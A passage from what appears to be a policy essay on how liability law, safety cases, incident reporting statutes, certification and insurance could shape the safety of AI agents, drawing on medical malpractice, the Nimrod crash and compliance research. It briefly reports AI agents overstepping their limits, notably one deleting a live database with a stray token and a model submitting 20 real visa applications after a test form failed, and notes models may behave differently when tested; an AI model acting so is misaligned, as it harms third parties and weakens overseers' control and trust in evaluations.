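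Under both methods, hospital care was about 5% lower for patients who could not sue. NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) reports that the study used the records of nearly 12 million people from 2003 to 2013, and that diagnostic testing was 22% lower without the threat of a lawsuit. Deaths and readmissions were no worse, though the researchers did not consider this conclusive. They also cautioned that military doctors are more likely than other doctors to be salaried, and that active-duty patients are healthier than most.

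The 93% and the 5% are compatible because they measure different things. The survey counted doctors who ever practise defensively, while the military study measured how much care falls when the threat of a lawsuit is removed. If 93% of doctors practised defensively and this accounted for 5.4% of each one's spending, it would account for 5% of all spending. Many defensive orders also have a medical purpose, so doctors would make some of them anyway. ECRI's *Study Highlights Disconnect in Physician Attitudes about Defensive Medicine and Actual Costs* (2014) describes a smaller study in which 36 hospital doctors rated 4,215 of their own orders. They called 28% of the orders at least partly defensive, but these made up 13% of the costs. The 5% may still be too low for medicine as a whole, because a doctor who learned to practise defensively may not change habits for the few patients who can't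 sue.

Frakes and Gruber found the opposite effect in childbirth. *Defensive Medicine and Obstetric Practices* reports that immunity increased the use of caesareans, again with no measurable harm to patients. People often blame lawsuits for unnecessary caesareans, so fear of liability may not push decisions in the direction one expects.

Defensive medicine may well protect doctors from malpractice claims. Harvard Medical School's *Does Defensive Medicine 'Work'?* describes a study in which doctors who spent more faced fewer claims. This could be because the extra tests caught problems, which would help patients, or because they merely made the doctors look careful.

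Companies that deploy agents could copy both behaviours by adding unnecessary approval prompts or refusing to use agents where they would help. But an insurer usually pays for a doctor's extra scan, which may also earn the doctor a fee, whereas a deployer pays for its own extra reviewers. The deployer therefore has less reason to buy expensive checks that achieve nothing and more reason to buy cheap documents that look good. It can also test which checks are useful more easily than a hospital, which can't treat the same patient both with and without a scan. A company can run an agent through 10,000 recorded tasks with and without a confirmation step and count the bad deletions.

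### Whether malpractice lawsuits improve care

Extra tests would matter less if the fear of liability behind them also made doctors safer. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 American studies that compared the quality of care under higher and lower liability risk. The studies measured that risk using factors such as insurance premiums, the number of paid claims and laws that cap damages.

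| Outcome | Studies | No sign that liability improved care | Some sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstetric care | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Deaths outside obstetrics | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Readmissions and avoidable admissions | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Other measures, such as complications and patient satisfaction | 12 | 7 | 5 |

Some studies appear in more than one row. The "some sign" column overstates the evidence, because many studies tested many combinations and found an effect in only a few. One study of births ran 56 statistical models. Two linked more claims to better outcomes, one linked them to worse outcomes, and the other 53 showed no significant link. At the usual significance threshold, chance alone would produce about three significant results out of 56.

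A few studies did find a larger effect of liability on safety. In one, 62 of 93 models showed avoidable injuries rising after five states capped damages for pain and suffering. Mello and colleagues found no obvious flaw in this study beyond its narrow focus, though with only five states, other changes could have affected the result. Another study linked a doubling of a county's malpractice awards to a 2% fall in deaths from all causes, which is hard to believe because medical injuries cause only a small share of deaths.

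Almost all of this research compares more liability with less. Only the military study included patients with no right to sue, so the review can't show what would happen if nobody could sue. *Does Malpractice Liability Promote Patient Safety?* (Saks and Landsman, 2022) focuses on how hard it is to design a study that would detect any safety effect. The evidence gives good reason to doubt that higher awards would make hospitals safer, but it doesn't show that liability does nothing for safety.

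Mello and colleagues suggest several reasons for the weak effect. Most negligent injuries never lead to a claim, and many claims have little merit, so doctors don't see a lawsuit as information about their work. Most doctors have enough insurance to cover an award, and a claim doesn't usually raise their own premiums. Doctors also complain that they don't know what the law requires. Many errors are momentary lapses, which the threat of a lawsuit can do little to prevent.

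These reasons apply unevenly to agents. People who lose $31 to an agent won't sue, and deployers have even less idea than doctors what the law requires. But giving an agent a powerful token is a deliberate decision rather than a momentary lapse. The defendant is also usually a company. Mello and colleagues expect organisations to respond more to liability than individual doctors do, because they bear more of the cost of claims and can change how everyone works. *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), a commentary on the review, adds that doctors who run small businesses and buy their own insurance are becoming rare. Liability could therefore affect large deployers more than it has affected doctors, though nobody has measured this.

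### Changing the standard instead of the damages

*Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* (Frakes and Jena, 2014) is especially useful for thinking about AI because it separates the size of the penalty from the content of the rule. Courts mostly judge malpractice by whether a doctor did what other doctors do. Frakes and Jena point out that this rule gives doctors as a group little reason to improve, because they set their own standard. Capping damages then changes only the penalty for misjudging what a court will consider customary.

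They tested this with hospital records from 1979 to 2005 and health surveys from 1987 to 2008, and found that caps on damages had almost no effect. Even at the favourable end of the statistical range, having no cap was associated with only 2% fewer deaths among hospital patients with conditions such as heart attacks and strokes.

But some states had also changed the standard itself, from comparing doctors with others nearby to comparing them with doctors across the country. Care improved substantially where this raised the standard and did not get worse where it lowered the standard. The published version, Frakes and Jena (2016), says only that quality "may improve" after such a change.

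If this is right, a clear statement that deployers must keep agents away from access tokens that can delete live data would do more for safety than doubling the damages for a deletion. But that rule would be harder to write than the medical one. When a state adopted the national standard, its doctors could copy good practice from other states, whereas deployers have few settled practices to copy. A rule written around one generation of agents might also be out of date a year later, though a rule about what the agent can access should last longer than one about how the model behaves.

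### Product safety and innovation

Viscusi reviewed the evidence on manufacturers in 2012 and called product liability's record mixed. The United States has become safer, with motor vehicle deaths falling from 33.38 per 10,000 vehicles in 1913 to 1.51 in 2008. Such long trends can't show what liability did, because roads, medicine and regulation improved as well. Accident rates also did not move with liability costs, which surged in the mid-1980s without any matching increase in danger.

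More direct tests also offer little evidence that liability improves safety. Viscusi compared states that allow punitive damages with states that don't, looking at chemical accidents, toxic releases, accidental deaths and several other risks, and found no sign that punitive damages deterred any of them. He also cites Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd, who credit limits on liability with preventing 24,000 accidental deaths between 1981 and 2000. That total deserves caution because the net figure depends on which reforms one counts. In related work by Shepherd that Mello and colleagues reviewed, deaths fell after two kinds of reform, rose after two others and did not clearly change after the remaining two.

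In a study of 29 product liability cases, Viscusi and Joni Hersch found that a company's share price fell significantly after an award against it, and also fell on news of a pending lawsuit. With Michael Moore, Viscusi found that spending on research and development rose with liability costs when those costs were low compared with sales, then levelled off and fell when they were very high. A moderate threat of liability may encourage a company to redesign a product, and an extreme one may encourage it to give up. Viscusi acknowledges that cause and effect are hard to separate here.

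The same research found that liability costs weighed most heavily on industries with many patents and new products. Viscusi takes this as a sign that courts dislike novelty, though the cause may simply be that new products lead to more accidents while people learn to use them. He has separate evidence from an experiment in which state judges chose which of two drugs a company should sell. The old drug killed one patient in 100,000. The best estimate for the new one was one in 150,000, but the true figure could have been anywhere from zero to one in 50,000. Most of the judges (57%) chose the old drug, explaining that a company attracts less blame for a familiar danger. Courts might likewise be harder on a company that replaces a clerk with an AI agent, even if the agent makes fewer mistakes, because its mistakes are less familiar.

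In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo use better-controlled comparisons to study medical implants after patients with failed jaw and breast implants began suing the suppliers of the raw materials. DuPont had sold small amounts of Teflon to a maker of jaw implants, and when that maker went bankrupt, patients sued DuPont. Large suppliers earned little from implants and stopped selling to implant makers. Patents for new implants then fell sharply compared with patents for other medical devices, while the suppliers' own patenting hardly changed. In 1998 Congress passed a law protecting the suppliers.

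Two other papers by Galasso and Luo show that liability and public alarm can encourage safer technology. *Tort Reform and Innovation* finds fewer patents for medical devices in states that limited doctors' liability, especially in the specialties where doctors are sued most, perhaps because doctors had less need for tools that prevent injuries. *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* finds that companies developed more technology for reducing radiation doses after the press reported in late 2009 that hospital scanners had given patients too much radiation.

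The implant case suggests that liability could restrict the supply of AI models. A model developer that faced lawsuits over every product built on its model might refuse to let hospitals or banks use it. It would be less likely than DuPont to leave the market altogether, because companies that build agents are among its main customers, while implant makers were a small part of DuPont's business. It could also reduce its legal risk without withdrawing, for example by blocking certain tools, whereas DuPont could not control what a surgeon did with Teflon.

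Liability can also change how carefully customers behave. In 1994 Congress ended most lawsuits against manufacturers of small aircraft over planes more than 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok, in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), found that accidents in those planes became less likely afterwards, and that pilots and owners seemed to take more care. Pilots control much of what happens to a small plane, just as PocketOS controlled where it kept its token. If courts made developers pay for all harm, deployers might become careless. That argument does not apply to outsiders like the drivers at the rental counter, who could not have prevented the harm.

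### Compliance structures that courts accept

Employment law has the best evidence on what happens when courts give credit for paperwork. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination without specifying how employers should avoid it. Companies responded by writing anti-discrimination policies, appointing equal opportunity officers and setting up complaint procedures. The sociologist Lauren Edelman argued that once these measures became common, judges began to treat them as what the law required, so companies had in effect written their own legal standard.

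Edelman and colleagues tested the idea in *When Organizations Rule* (2011), using a sample of 1,024 federal court opinions in civil rights cases from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges became more likely over time to treat the existence of such a structure as evidence that the employer had behaved fairly, without asking whether it worked. In 1998 the Supreme Court made part of this approach law by ruling that an employer can defend certain harassment claims by showing that it took reasonable care to prevent harassment and that the employee unreasonably failed to use its complaint procedure. A sham procedure shouldn't qualify, but a judge has to look beyond the written policy to recognize one.

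The law professor Kimberly Krawiec extended the criticism to company compliance programmes generally in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003). In several areas, American law treats companies with these programmes more leniently, for example by lowering criminal fines. Krawiec found little evidence that the programmes reduce misconduct, and argued that many serve mainly to protect the company's reputation and lower its liability. She expected this to lead to too little deterrence and a growing industry selling programmes that don't work. The lift company in the earlier example bought a similar product, a template risk assessment.

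Some of these structures do work. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly, in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), followed 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002 to see what raised the share of women and black people in management. Diversity training and diversity ratings for managers raised it very little. Making particular people responsible for progress, through a task force or a full-time post, raised it the most. Training is easy to buy and to show a judge, so this is fairly direct evidence that a visible measure may not be an effective one.

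Companies that deploy agents are in a similar position to employers facing discrimination law in 1965, with a general duty, no settled method of meeting it, and many consultants. If judges begin accepting a certificate for an AI management system as proof of care, the certificate could become the standard before anyone knows whether certified companies have fewer accidents. But courts can
 judge an agent's safeguards on better evidence. A judge in a discrimination case had to guess from a handful of complaints whether a complaint procedure worked in practice, whereas a court can use an agent's logs to count the dangerous actions an approval step stopped, though the plaintiff must first obtain the logs and pay an expert to read them.

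### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. British regulators have required them for offshore platforms, railways and nuclear plants, and the armed forces use them for aircraft. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had also introduced safety cases, so the failure of an earlier one is directly relevant.

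On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had reached a very hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not get to and that had no fire suppression system. The government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate, and published his findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

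BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case, a Ministry of Defence team did the third, and QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. It concluded that the aircraft was safe. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that a careful one would have prevented the crash.

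The safety case listed the danger of fire from the hot pipe as Hazard H73, but BAE Systems never properly assessed it and left it marked "Open" and "Unclassified". Across the safety case, 40% of the hazards were still open and 30% unclassified. The Review found that at the handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems deliberately did not tell its customer how much it had left undone. Haddon-Cave recalled in a speech to nuclear engineers that one of the handovers took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon (*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, 2017). The ministry's team signed off the work without reading the reports carefully, then rated H73 as "Tolerable". QinetiQ also signed off, without having read any of the reports.

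Everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so the safety case only had to confirm what they believed. But a hot air duct had ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004, and the fleet had a history of fuel leaks. The Review's chapter on the years before the crash criticises managers for failing to monitor trends in the leaks or analyse past duct failures. The crews and engineers who flew and maintained the aircraft had no part in the safety case, and very few knew it existed.

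Haddon-Cave said in the speech that military safety cases had led to "paper safety" at the expense of real safety. Consultants made the safety cases long partly to justify their invoices. Writers gave minor hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and auditors checked the process but not whether the argument was right. He noted that Lord Cullen had heard many of the same complaints about the railways in the earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash.

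Haddon-Cave still called safety cases invaluable when used properly. He wanted the armed forces to write their own, keep them short, involve the people who operate the equipment and rename them "risk cases", so that nobody would start by assuming the equipment was safe. The UK government's military manual *MASSC Issue 3* still covers the Nimrod mistakes, as does the guide for inspectors from ONR, the nuclear regulator. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) proposes a method with the same purpose, in which people developing the safety argument also look for ways the system might not be safe. Sujan et al. (2016) compared six British industries and similarly concluded that hospitals would do better to use safety cases to set out risks than to prove to a regulator that care is acceptably safe.

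### Whether safety cases prevent accidents

Nimrod was one bad safety case, and critics may have given it too much weight. The engineer Nancy Leveson cited it in a paper sceptical of safety cases. Wilkinson replied in *Review of Leveson Paper* that her criticism of their use offshore did not match the published data from the North Sea. Britain began requiring safety cases there after the *Piper Alpha* oil platform exploded in 1988 and killed 167 people, and no platform accident in British waters has killed nearly as many since. But the government also created a new regulator, and companies changed their equipment, so the improvement can't be credited to safety cases alone.

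*Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* finds a large literature on how to write and review safety cases, but very little research on whether they make anything safer. It proposes testing each claim their supporters make, including claims about which needs a safety case meets and how it meets them. Until somebody does this, a jury should treat a safety case like any other company document and ask what changed because of it.

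An AI safety case would go out of date faster than the Nimrod's. The aircraft's dangerous features dated from about 1969, 1979 and 1989, so a good analysis would have stayed valid for years. A developer may change its model several times in one year, and a deployer can add a tool to an agent in an afternoon. A safety case written for an agent without email access is little evidence that the agent is safe once it has that access.

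Agents are much easier to test, though, than the Nimrod, which engineers could not repeatedly set on fire to check an assumption. If an AI safety case includes the claim that an agent cannot delete the live database, engineers can automatically test this on every new version and block the release of any that fails. This works better for claims about permissions than for claims about a model's intentions, since a model might behave well in a test and badly in use. A deployer could still repeat the Nimrod mistake if it logs every failed deletion but nobody reads the log.

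### Checklists and incident reports

Surgeons have some of the best evidence that a simple document can save lives. Alex Haynes and colleagues (2009) introduced a 19-item checklist at eight hospitals around the world. Before an operation, the team had to confirm details such as the patient's identity, the site of the operation and whether the patient had received antibiotics. The death rate fell from 1.5% among 3,733 patients before the change to 0.8% among 3,955 afterwards, and the complication rate fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

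The study had no control group, and a larger one found no clear benefit. Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly on whether they used surgical checklists. David Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared more than 100,000 operations before 101 hospitals adopted a checklist with more than 100,000 afterwards. Deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, which could have been chance, and complications barely changed. The hospitals had less room to improve than some in the earlier study. They also reported using the checklist in almost every operation, but some teams may have ticked the boxes without doing the checks.

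In Michigan, Peter Pronovost and colleagues (2006) used a short list of precautions to reduce bloodstream infections from tubes placed in patients' veins. Across 103 intensive care units, the average rate fell from 7.7 infections per 1,000 days of use to 1.4 within 18 months. Nurses could stop a doctor who skipped a step, and each unit regularly received its own infection figures. When English hospitals copied the programme, infections fell just as fast in units that had not yet started it, so part of the Michigan improvement might have happened without the programme.

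Software can enforce a checklist in a way that a nurse cannot, by blocking a deletion until it has confirmed that a recent backup exists somewhere else. That check would have made PocketOS's accident much less serious. A box that a tired reviewer clicks 400 times in an afternoon would probably do little for safety, as with Ontario's checklist.

Incident reports can also prevent accidents by spreading information. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing 92 people, after its pilots misunderstood an approach instruction. A United Airlines crew had nearly done the same thing six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. The American government responded by setting up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots can report mistakes confidentially, and the system has collected more than a million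 reports. Flying has become far safer since then, though better aircraft and training contributed and no controlled study has isolated the effect of reporting.

Anaesthetists used malpractice lawsuits to learn how patients were being harmed. In 1985 their American professional society began studying the files of closed claims, and found that many patients had suffered brain damage or died because nobody noticed in time that they weren't getting enough oxygen. The society adopted monitoring standards the following year, and new devices that measured oxygen in the blood spread quickly. Severe injuries from breathing problems became a smaller share of claims, and anaesthetists' insurance premiums fell. The devices might have spread without the lawsuits, but the profession learned from the claim files where to use them.

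Companies could learn from agents' accidents much faster, since a log can preserve every command and an engineer can replay the task the same day. A developer could also search its logs for near misses, such as an agent that found a stray token and didn't use it, without waiting for a report. The remaining difficulty, as with United's pilots in 1974, is getting warnings to other companies. Crane posted publicly about his lost database, but a deployer whose agent nearly deletes a database has little reason to tell outsiders.

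## Laws and insurance terms that reward testing and reporting in advance

A company whose agent nearly deletes a database would have more reason to tell others and test more thoroughly next time if it knew how a court would treat the resulting records. Legislatures can settle that by statute before anyone is hurt, and insurers can reward testing and reporting with lower premiums. But if a company can cheaply satisfy the terms without lowering the chance of harm, it probably will.

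Statutes use four main devices:

| Device | What the company does | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Safe harbour | Takes the steps listed in the statute | A defence to certain claims |
| Rebuttable presumption of reasonable care | Takes the steps listed in the statute | The court assumes it was careful unless the other side proves otherwise |
| Bar on use as evidence | Sends a report to a named body | Nobody can use that report against it in court |
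| Duty to report | Reports certain incidents by a deadline | It avoids a penalty |

Each of these can apply to lawsuits by injured people, to enforcement by regulators, or to both. The protections in the Texas and Colorado AI acts apply only to enforcement by the state, so they would make no difference if a car rental firm sued over the PocketOS deletion.

### Texas and Colorado

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It bans a short list of mostly intentional wrongs, such as building an AI system to encourage suicide or crime. Only the state can enforce it, with penalties of up to $200,000 for a violation that the company cannot cure. A company is not liable if it discovers the violation through testing, including red-teaming, or through feedback from other people. Discovery through an internal review also counts if the company substantially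 complies with NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognised framework.

This removes one reason not to test, since a company need not fear that its own red team will expose it to a fine. But the Texas defence requires only that the company discover the violation. Read literally, it would protect a company that found a violation and did not fix it, although a judge might refuse to read it that way. The defence matters mostly to companies that did not or could not cure the violation, because a separate provision requires the attorney general to give a company 60 days' notice and bars a suit if the company cures the violation in that time.

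The act also does not keep the red-team report out of private lawsuits. If a company uses the report to defeat the attorney general's case, a negligence plaintiff could use the same report to prove that the company had notice of the risk.

Colorado's AI act, passed in 2024, concerned discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. A deployer that ran a risk management programme, assessed the system's impact every year and gave people the required notices would have had a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care in any case the attorney general brought. The act also included a defence for violations found through red-teaming. Unlike the Texas defence, it required the company to cure the violation and follow a recognised framework.

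No company ever used either protection. Colorado's legislature postponed the act's start from February to June 2026, then replaced the act in May, before it took effect, with SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law drops the duty of care and the yearly assessments. It relies instead on notices and on letting people correct their data and ask for human review.

The presumption might have achieved less than companies hoped. A negligence plaintiff already has to prove a lack of care, so presuming that the defendant was careful adds little unless the statute also demands stronger proof. In a private case, the presumption would probably matter mainly because the judge would tell jurors about it. A company could also have earned Colorado's presumption largely by describing risks and controls in an assessment, even if the assessment changed nothing. The attorney general could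 have rebutted the presumption with statistics on thousands of loan decisions, but a plaintiff who lost a database in a single incident would have no such statistics.

### Ohio's data-security law

Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 binds courts in private lawsuits. It deals with stolen personal information, but it is a useful model for AI because it rewards security work that a company did before the breach. If customers bring a tort claim in Ohio alleging that poor security led to a breach, the company can defeat it by proving that it wrote, maintained and followed a cybersecurity programme that reasonably conformed to a recognised framework. The programme can be simpler if the company is small or holds less sensitive data. The defence does not apply to contract claims, and a company without a programme is not automatically negligent.

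Like other standards fixed in advance, this should reduce the effect of hindsight bias. But jurors must still judge whether the company "reasonably conforms", and they will know about the breach when they do. The company must also open its security records to the plaintiff to prove the defence, so the law will rarely end a case early.

A company may be able to qualify without improving its security, depending on which framework it picks. The statute accepts both the CIS Controls, which recommend concrete measures such as requiring a second proof of identity for remote access, and NIST's cybersecurity framework, which describes results and leaves the methods to the company. The company must also follow its written programme, so a policy that everyone ignored should not qualify. When a framework changes, the company generally has a year to catch up, which would be a long time for AI agents.

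As of early December 2026, there was no known study of whether Ohio's law reduced breaches, and no known reported decision in which a company won on this defence. Several states copied the idea anyway. Connecticut's version protects companies only from punitive damages, which may suit AI agents better. Viscusi's mock jurors awarded higher punitive damages against companies that had analysed a danger and put a monetary value on it. A rule like Connecticut's would make companies less afraid to write these analyses, while still letting victims recover their losses.

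### Keeping reports out of court

Companies also worry that a report to the government will become a plaintiff's strongest evidence. Congress addressed this in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. The act requires organizations in fields such as energy and banking to report serious cyberattacks within 72 hours, under rules written by the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. Plaintiffs cannot obtain these reports, or documents created solely to prepare them, in discovery or use them as evidence in any American court.

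The bar does not cover logs, emails and other records that would have existed anyway. The plaintiff therefore loses a convenient summary but keeps the underlying evidence. That seems fair, since the warning might protect other companies.

A 2005 federal law protects safety information that hospitals collect for patient-safety organisations. A Florida hospital argued that the law covered incident reports which state law already required it to keep, but Florida's Supreme Court rejected the argument in 2017, in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida*. If a similar law for AI lacked the word "solely", a developer could send its worst red-team findings to a protected body and then refuse to show them to anyone it had injured.

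A regulator can also encourage reports by promising to waive its own penalties. US aviation authorities generally waive the penalty for a pilot who reports a violation to NASA's reporting system within ten days. The waiver does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations, and it does not stop an injured passenger from suing.

Neither kind of protection requires the company to fix anything, so it could report every incident and continue to have them. The safety benefit depends on whether someone reads the reports and warns others.

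### Who has to report an AI incident

California's SB 53 requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of its incident categories apply only after someone has died or been hurt, or a catastrophe has begun. California officials said the Hugging Face breach fell below the threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI did notify the European authorities. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). However, GovAI points out that the European rules don't require an independent investigation afterwards.

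A reporting threshold based on injury misses incidents that did little harm but that other companies could learn from. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one example. Anthropic was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August 2026. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic reported the episode itself. The same behaviour with a payment form could have been expensive.

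Congress has not passed a reporting law for AI incidents. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House bill, would require companies to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and preserve the model's weights and the technical records of what it did, according to Rep. Lieu's office. The preservation requirement would be harder to satisfy with paperwork alone than the reporting requirement, and the records could later help a plaintiff prove causation.

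A duty to report problems can discourage a company from looking for them, because a company that barely monitors its agents will find little to report. The duty would be more useful if it came with a minimum standard for logging and monitoring.

### The White House's warning and its offer

On 9 October 2026, the day Anthropic disclosed the false police tip, the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned that it would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility", as quoted by Stanciuc. Days later the task force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a way for developers to report incidents to the government. NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA then published what Hoefer describes as voluntary practices for responding to incidents during training.

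The task force's warning described reporting as mandatory but did not say what would happen to companies that failed to report. Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm had told senators on 30 September that no existing law required AI companies to report when someone hacked or exploited their most advanced models. A task force statement cannot create such a law, though it might lead a regulator to investigate a company that did not report.

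At a private meeting on 12 November, the task force instead recommended that federal agencies limit companies' regulatory liability for the next 12 months, and possibly longer, to encourage AI companies to report critical incidents. No official text has surfaced. The account in *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) comes from an unnamed official, who said the old standards for acting against companies might be discouraging them from sharing important information. *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (EconoTimes, 2026), citing Reuters, describes the same discussion as partly about getting banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks. The proposed limits may therefore be meant for the victims of AI agents as much as for the agents' developers.

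As reported, the recommendation covers only regulators. Hugging Face or a state attorney general could still bring a case against OpenAI, and federal agencies might decline to follow the recommendation. A company's lawyer would be unwise to treat it as protection until an agency had put it in writing.

Supporters can fairly argue that the government learns more from a company that isn't afraid of it. But a careless company could get a year of leniency by sending in reports and changing nothing. Conditions like those in aviation would reduce that risk, especially if the company also had to show that it had fixed the cause. For now, reporting remains largely up to the companies. Fischer and Presta wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026), at the end of November, that companies decide how, when and what to report.

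### The AI Agent Accountability Act

On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would threaten companies with liability instead of offering them protection. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that the senators introduced the bill, but LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that they announced plans to introduce it.

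The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), in Chinese, gives the fullest account of its terms. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack but failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. An operator would be liable for knowingly letting an agent cause damage recklessly. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases.

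*The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the present statute requires proof of intent, and that Leonard Bailey, former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, would not bring a charge under it for these incidents. The attorney Elimu Kajunju is more willing to try, arguing that the earlier incidents have put developers on notice.

Under the Hawley–Murphy bill, prosecutors would have little trouble proving that a leading developer knew its agent could hack, because leading developers test for that ability and publish the results. A case would therefore depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable. The bill does not appear to list any safeguards that would be enough, so written policies would not guarantee protection. Even a careful company could not be sure beforehand that its safeguards were enough, because a jury would judge them after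 the attack.

Hawley argued for the bill at a hearing covered by Roll Call. He said an agent is a product, and a company that makes one recklessly should answer for the damage if it shuts down a bank or a hospital's emergency room. Other Republicans there worried more about falling behind China. A more specific objection is that criminal liability could discourage reporting. An engineer who might be prosecuted has good reason to call a lawyer before telling anyone what the agent did, which conflicts with the government's other policy of getting that information quickly.

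Ohm would let victims sue developers and deployers under the hacking statute. That would help a company like Hugging Face more than a prosecution would, because a fine goes to the government.

### The RISE Act

Senator Cynthia Lummis's Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect AI developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their tools. If a doctor relied on a faulty answer and a patient was harmed, the patient could sue the doctor but generally not the developer. To qualify, the developer would have to publish technical documents describing the model and its intended behavior, and tell professionals about its known failures and suitable uses. The developer would also have to update these documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a significant new failure. It would lose the protection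 if it acted recklessly or committed deliberate misconduct.

Unlike the Texas and Colorado acts, this bill would bind courts in private lawsuits. It might not help the maker of a coding agent, because programmers are not usually licensed professionals. Congress has not passed it, and it would have to be reintroduced if it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

Lummis's approach makes sense where a professional actually checks the answer. A doctor who knows that a system often misses small bleeds can look for them, so publishing the failure could prevent harm. But a developer has to disclose only the failures it knows about, so one that tests very little could publish a short, honest list and get the same immunity as one that spent years looking. The bill would also leave the doctor to pay for faults that no doctor could have detected. It would be harder to abuse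 if the developer also had to show how it had searched for failures.

The AI LEAD Act takes nearly the opposite approach. It makes developers liable and, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary, lets them decide which steps to take.

### Independent verification

Under an independent verification scheme, a government licenses private bodies to write safety standards and test companies against them, and it can withdraw the licence of a body that does this badly. A developer that passes gets some protection in court, such as a presumption of reasonable care. An early version of California's SB 813, a 2025 bill, would have given certified developers a defence to claims for injury and property damage, but the legislature did not pass that version.

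Fathom, an American non-profit that supports these schemes, argues that negligence law sets the standard too late and leaves it to people without expertise. A juror may have to decide whether a company chose sensible tests ten years earlier, in a field that has since changed completely. Other companies would learn little from the verdict about what to do now. Experts could instead update the standard every few months. Fathom accepts that injured people still need a chance to have their case heard in court, and a presumption would preserve more of that chance than an immunity would.

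The main objection is that a company may choose and pay the body that tests it. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied this problem in Gujarat, India, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. The auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In a two-year experiment, the researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

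A verification scheme for agents could copy all three changes. Rechecking might be easier, because a second team can run the same agent through the same tasks. If developers chose their own verifiers and nobody rechecked the results, they could easily get a certificate without making their agents safer. Even under a well-run scheme, a certificate would go out of date as quickly as a safety case.

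Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, wants Congress to require "embedded evaluations", in which outside researchers have the same access as employees throughout development. His company could profit from this rule, but the rule would make it harder for a developer to prepare a well-behaved version just for inspection. Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft would require federal evaluations of advanced systems and fine developers that refuse at least $1 million a day, according to Barnes & Thornburg.

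Other proposals deal with agents more directly. Senator Mark Warner's bill would create a Federal Trade Commission registry of trusted, secure agents, according to a summary from his office (2026). A House bill would give NIST a year to write standards for identifying agents and the people behind them. The standards would be voluntary for most companies, but the bill would push federal contractors to meet them, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). Even a voluntary standard would give courts a dated document for judging later conduct.

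### How insurers could price safety

Unlike most certifiers, an insurer has to pay when its judgement is wrong. It can encourage safety by charging careful companies less, inspecting companies before insuring them, and refusing to cover certain accidents. How well these measures work depends on what the insurer can observe.

Suppose the company whose agent schedules lift repairs always has to pay if the $10 million accident happens, and buys full insurance. An engineer costs $60,000 a year and cuts the chance of an accident from 2% to 1%. An insurer that adds 20% to expected claims to cover its costs and profit would charge $240,000 without the engineer and $120,000 with one. The table shows the company's total yearly cost, including the engineer's pay, under three ways of setting the premium.

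| How the insurer sets the premium | No engineer | One engineer |
|---|---|---|
| It checks whether the engineer does the work | $240,000 | $180,000 |
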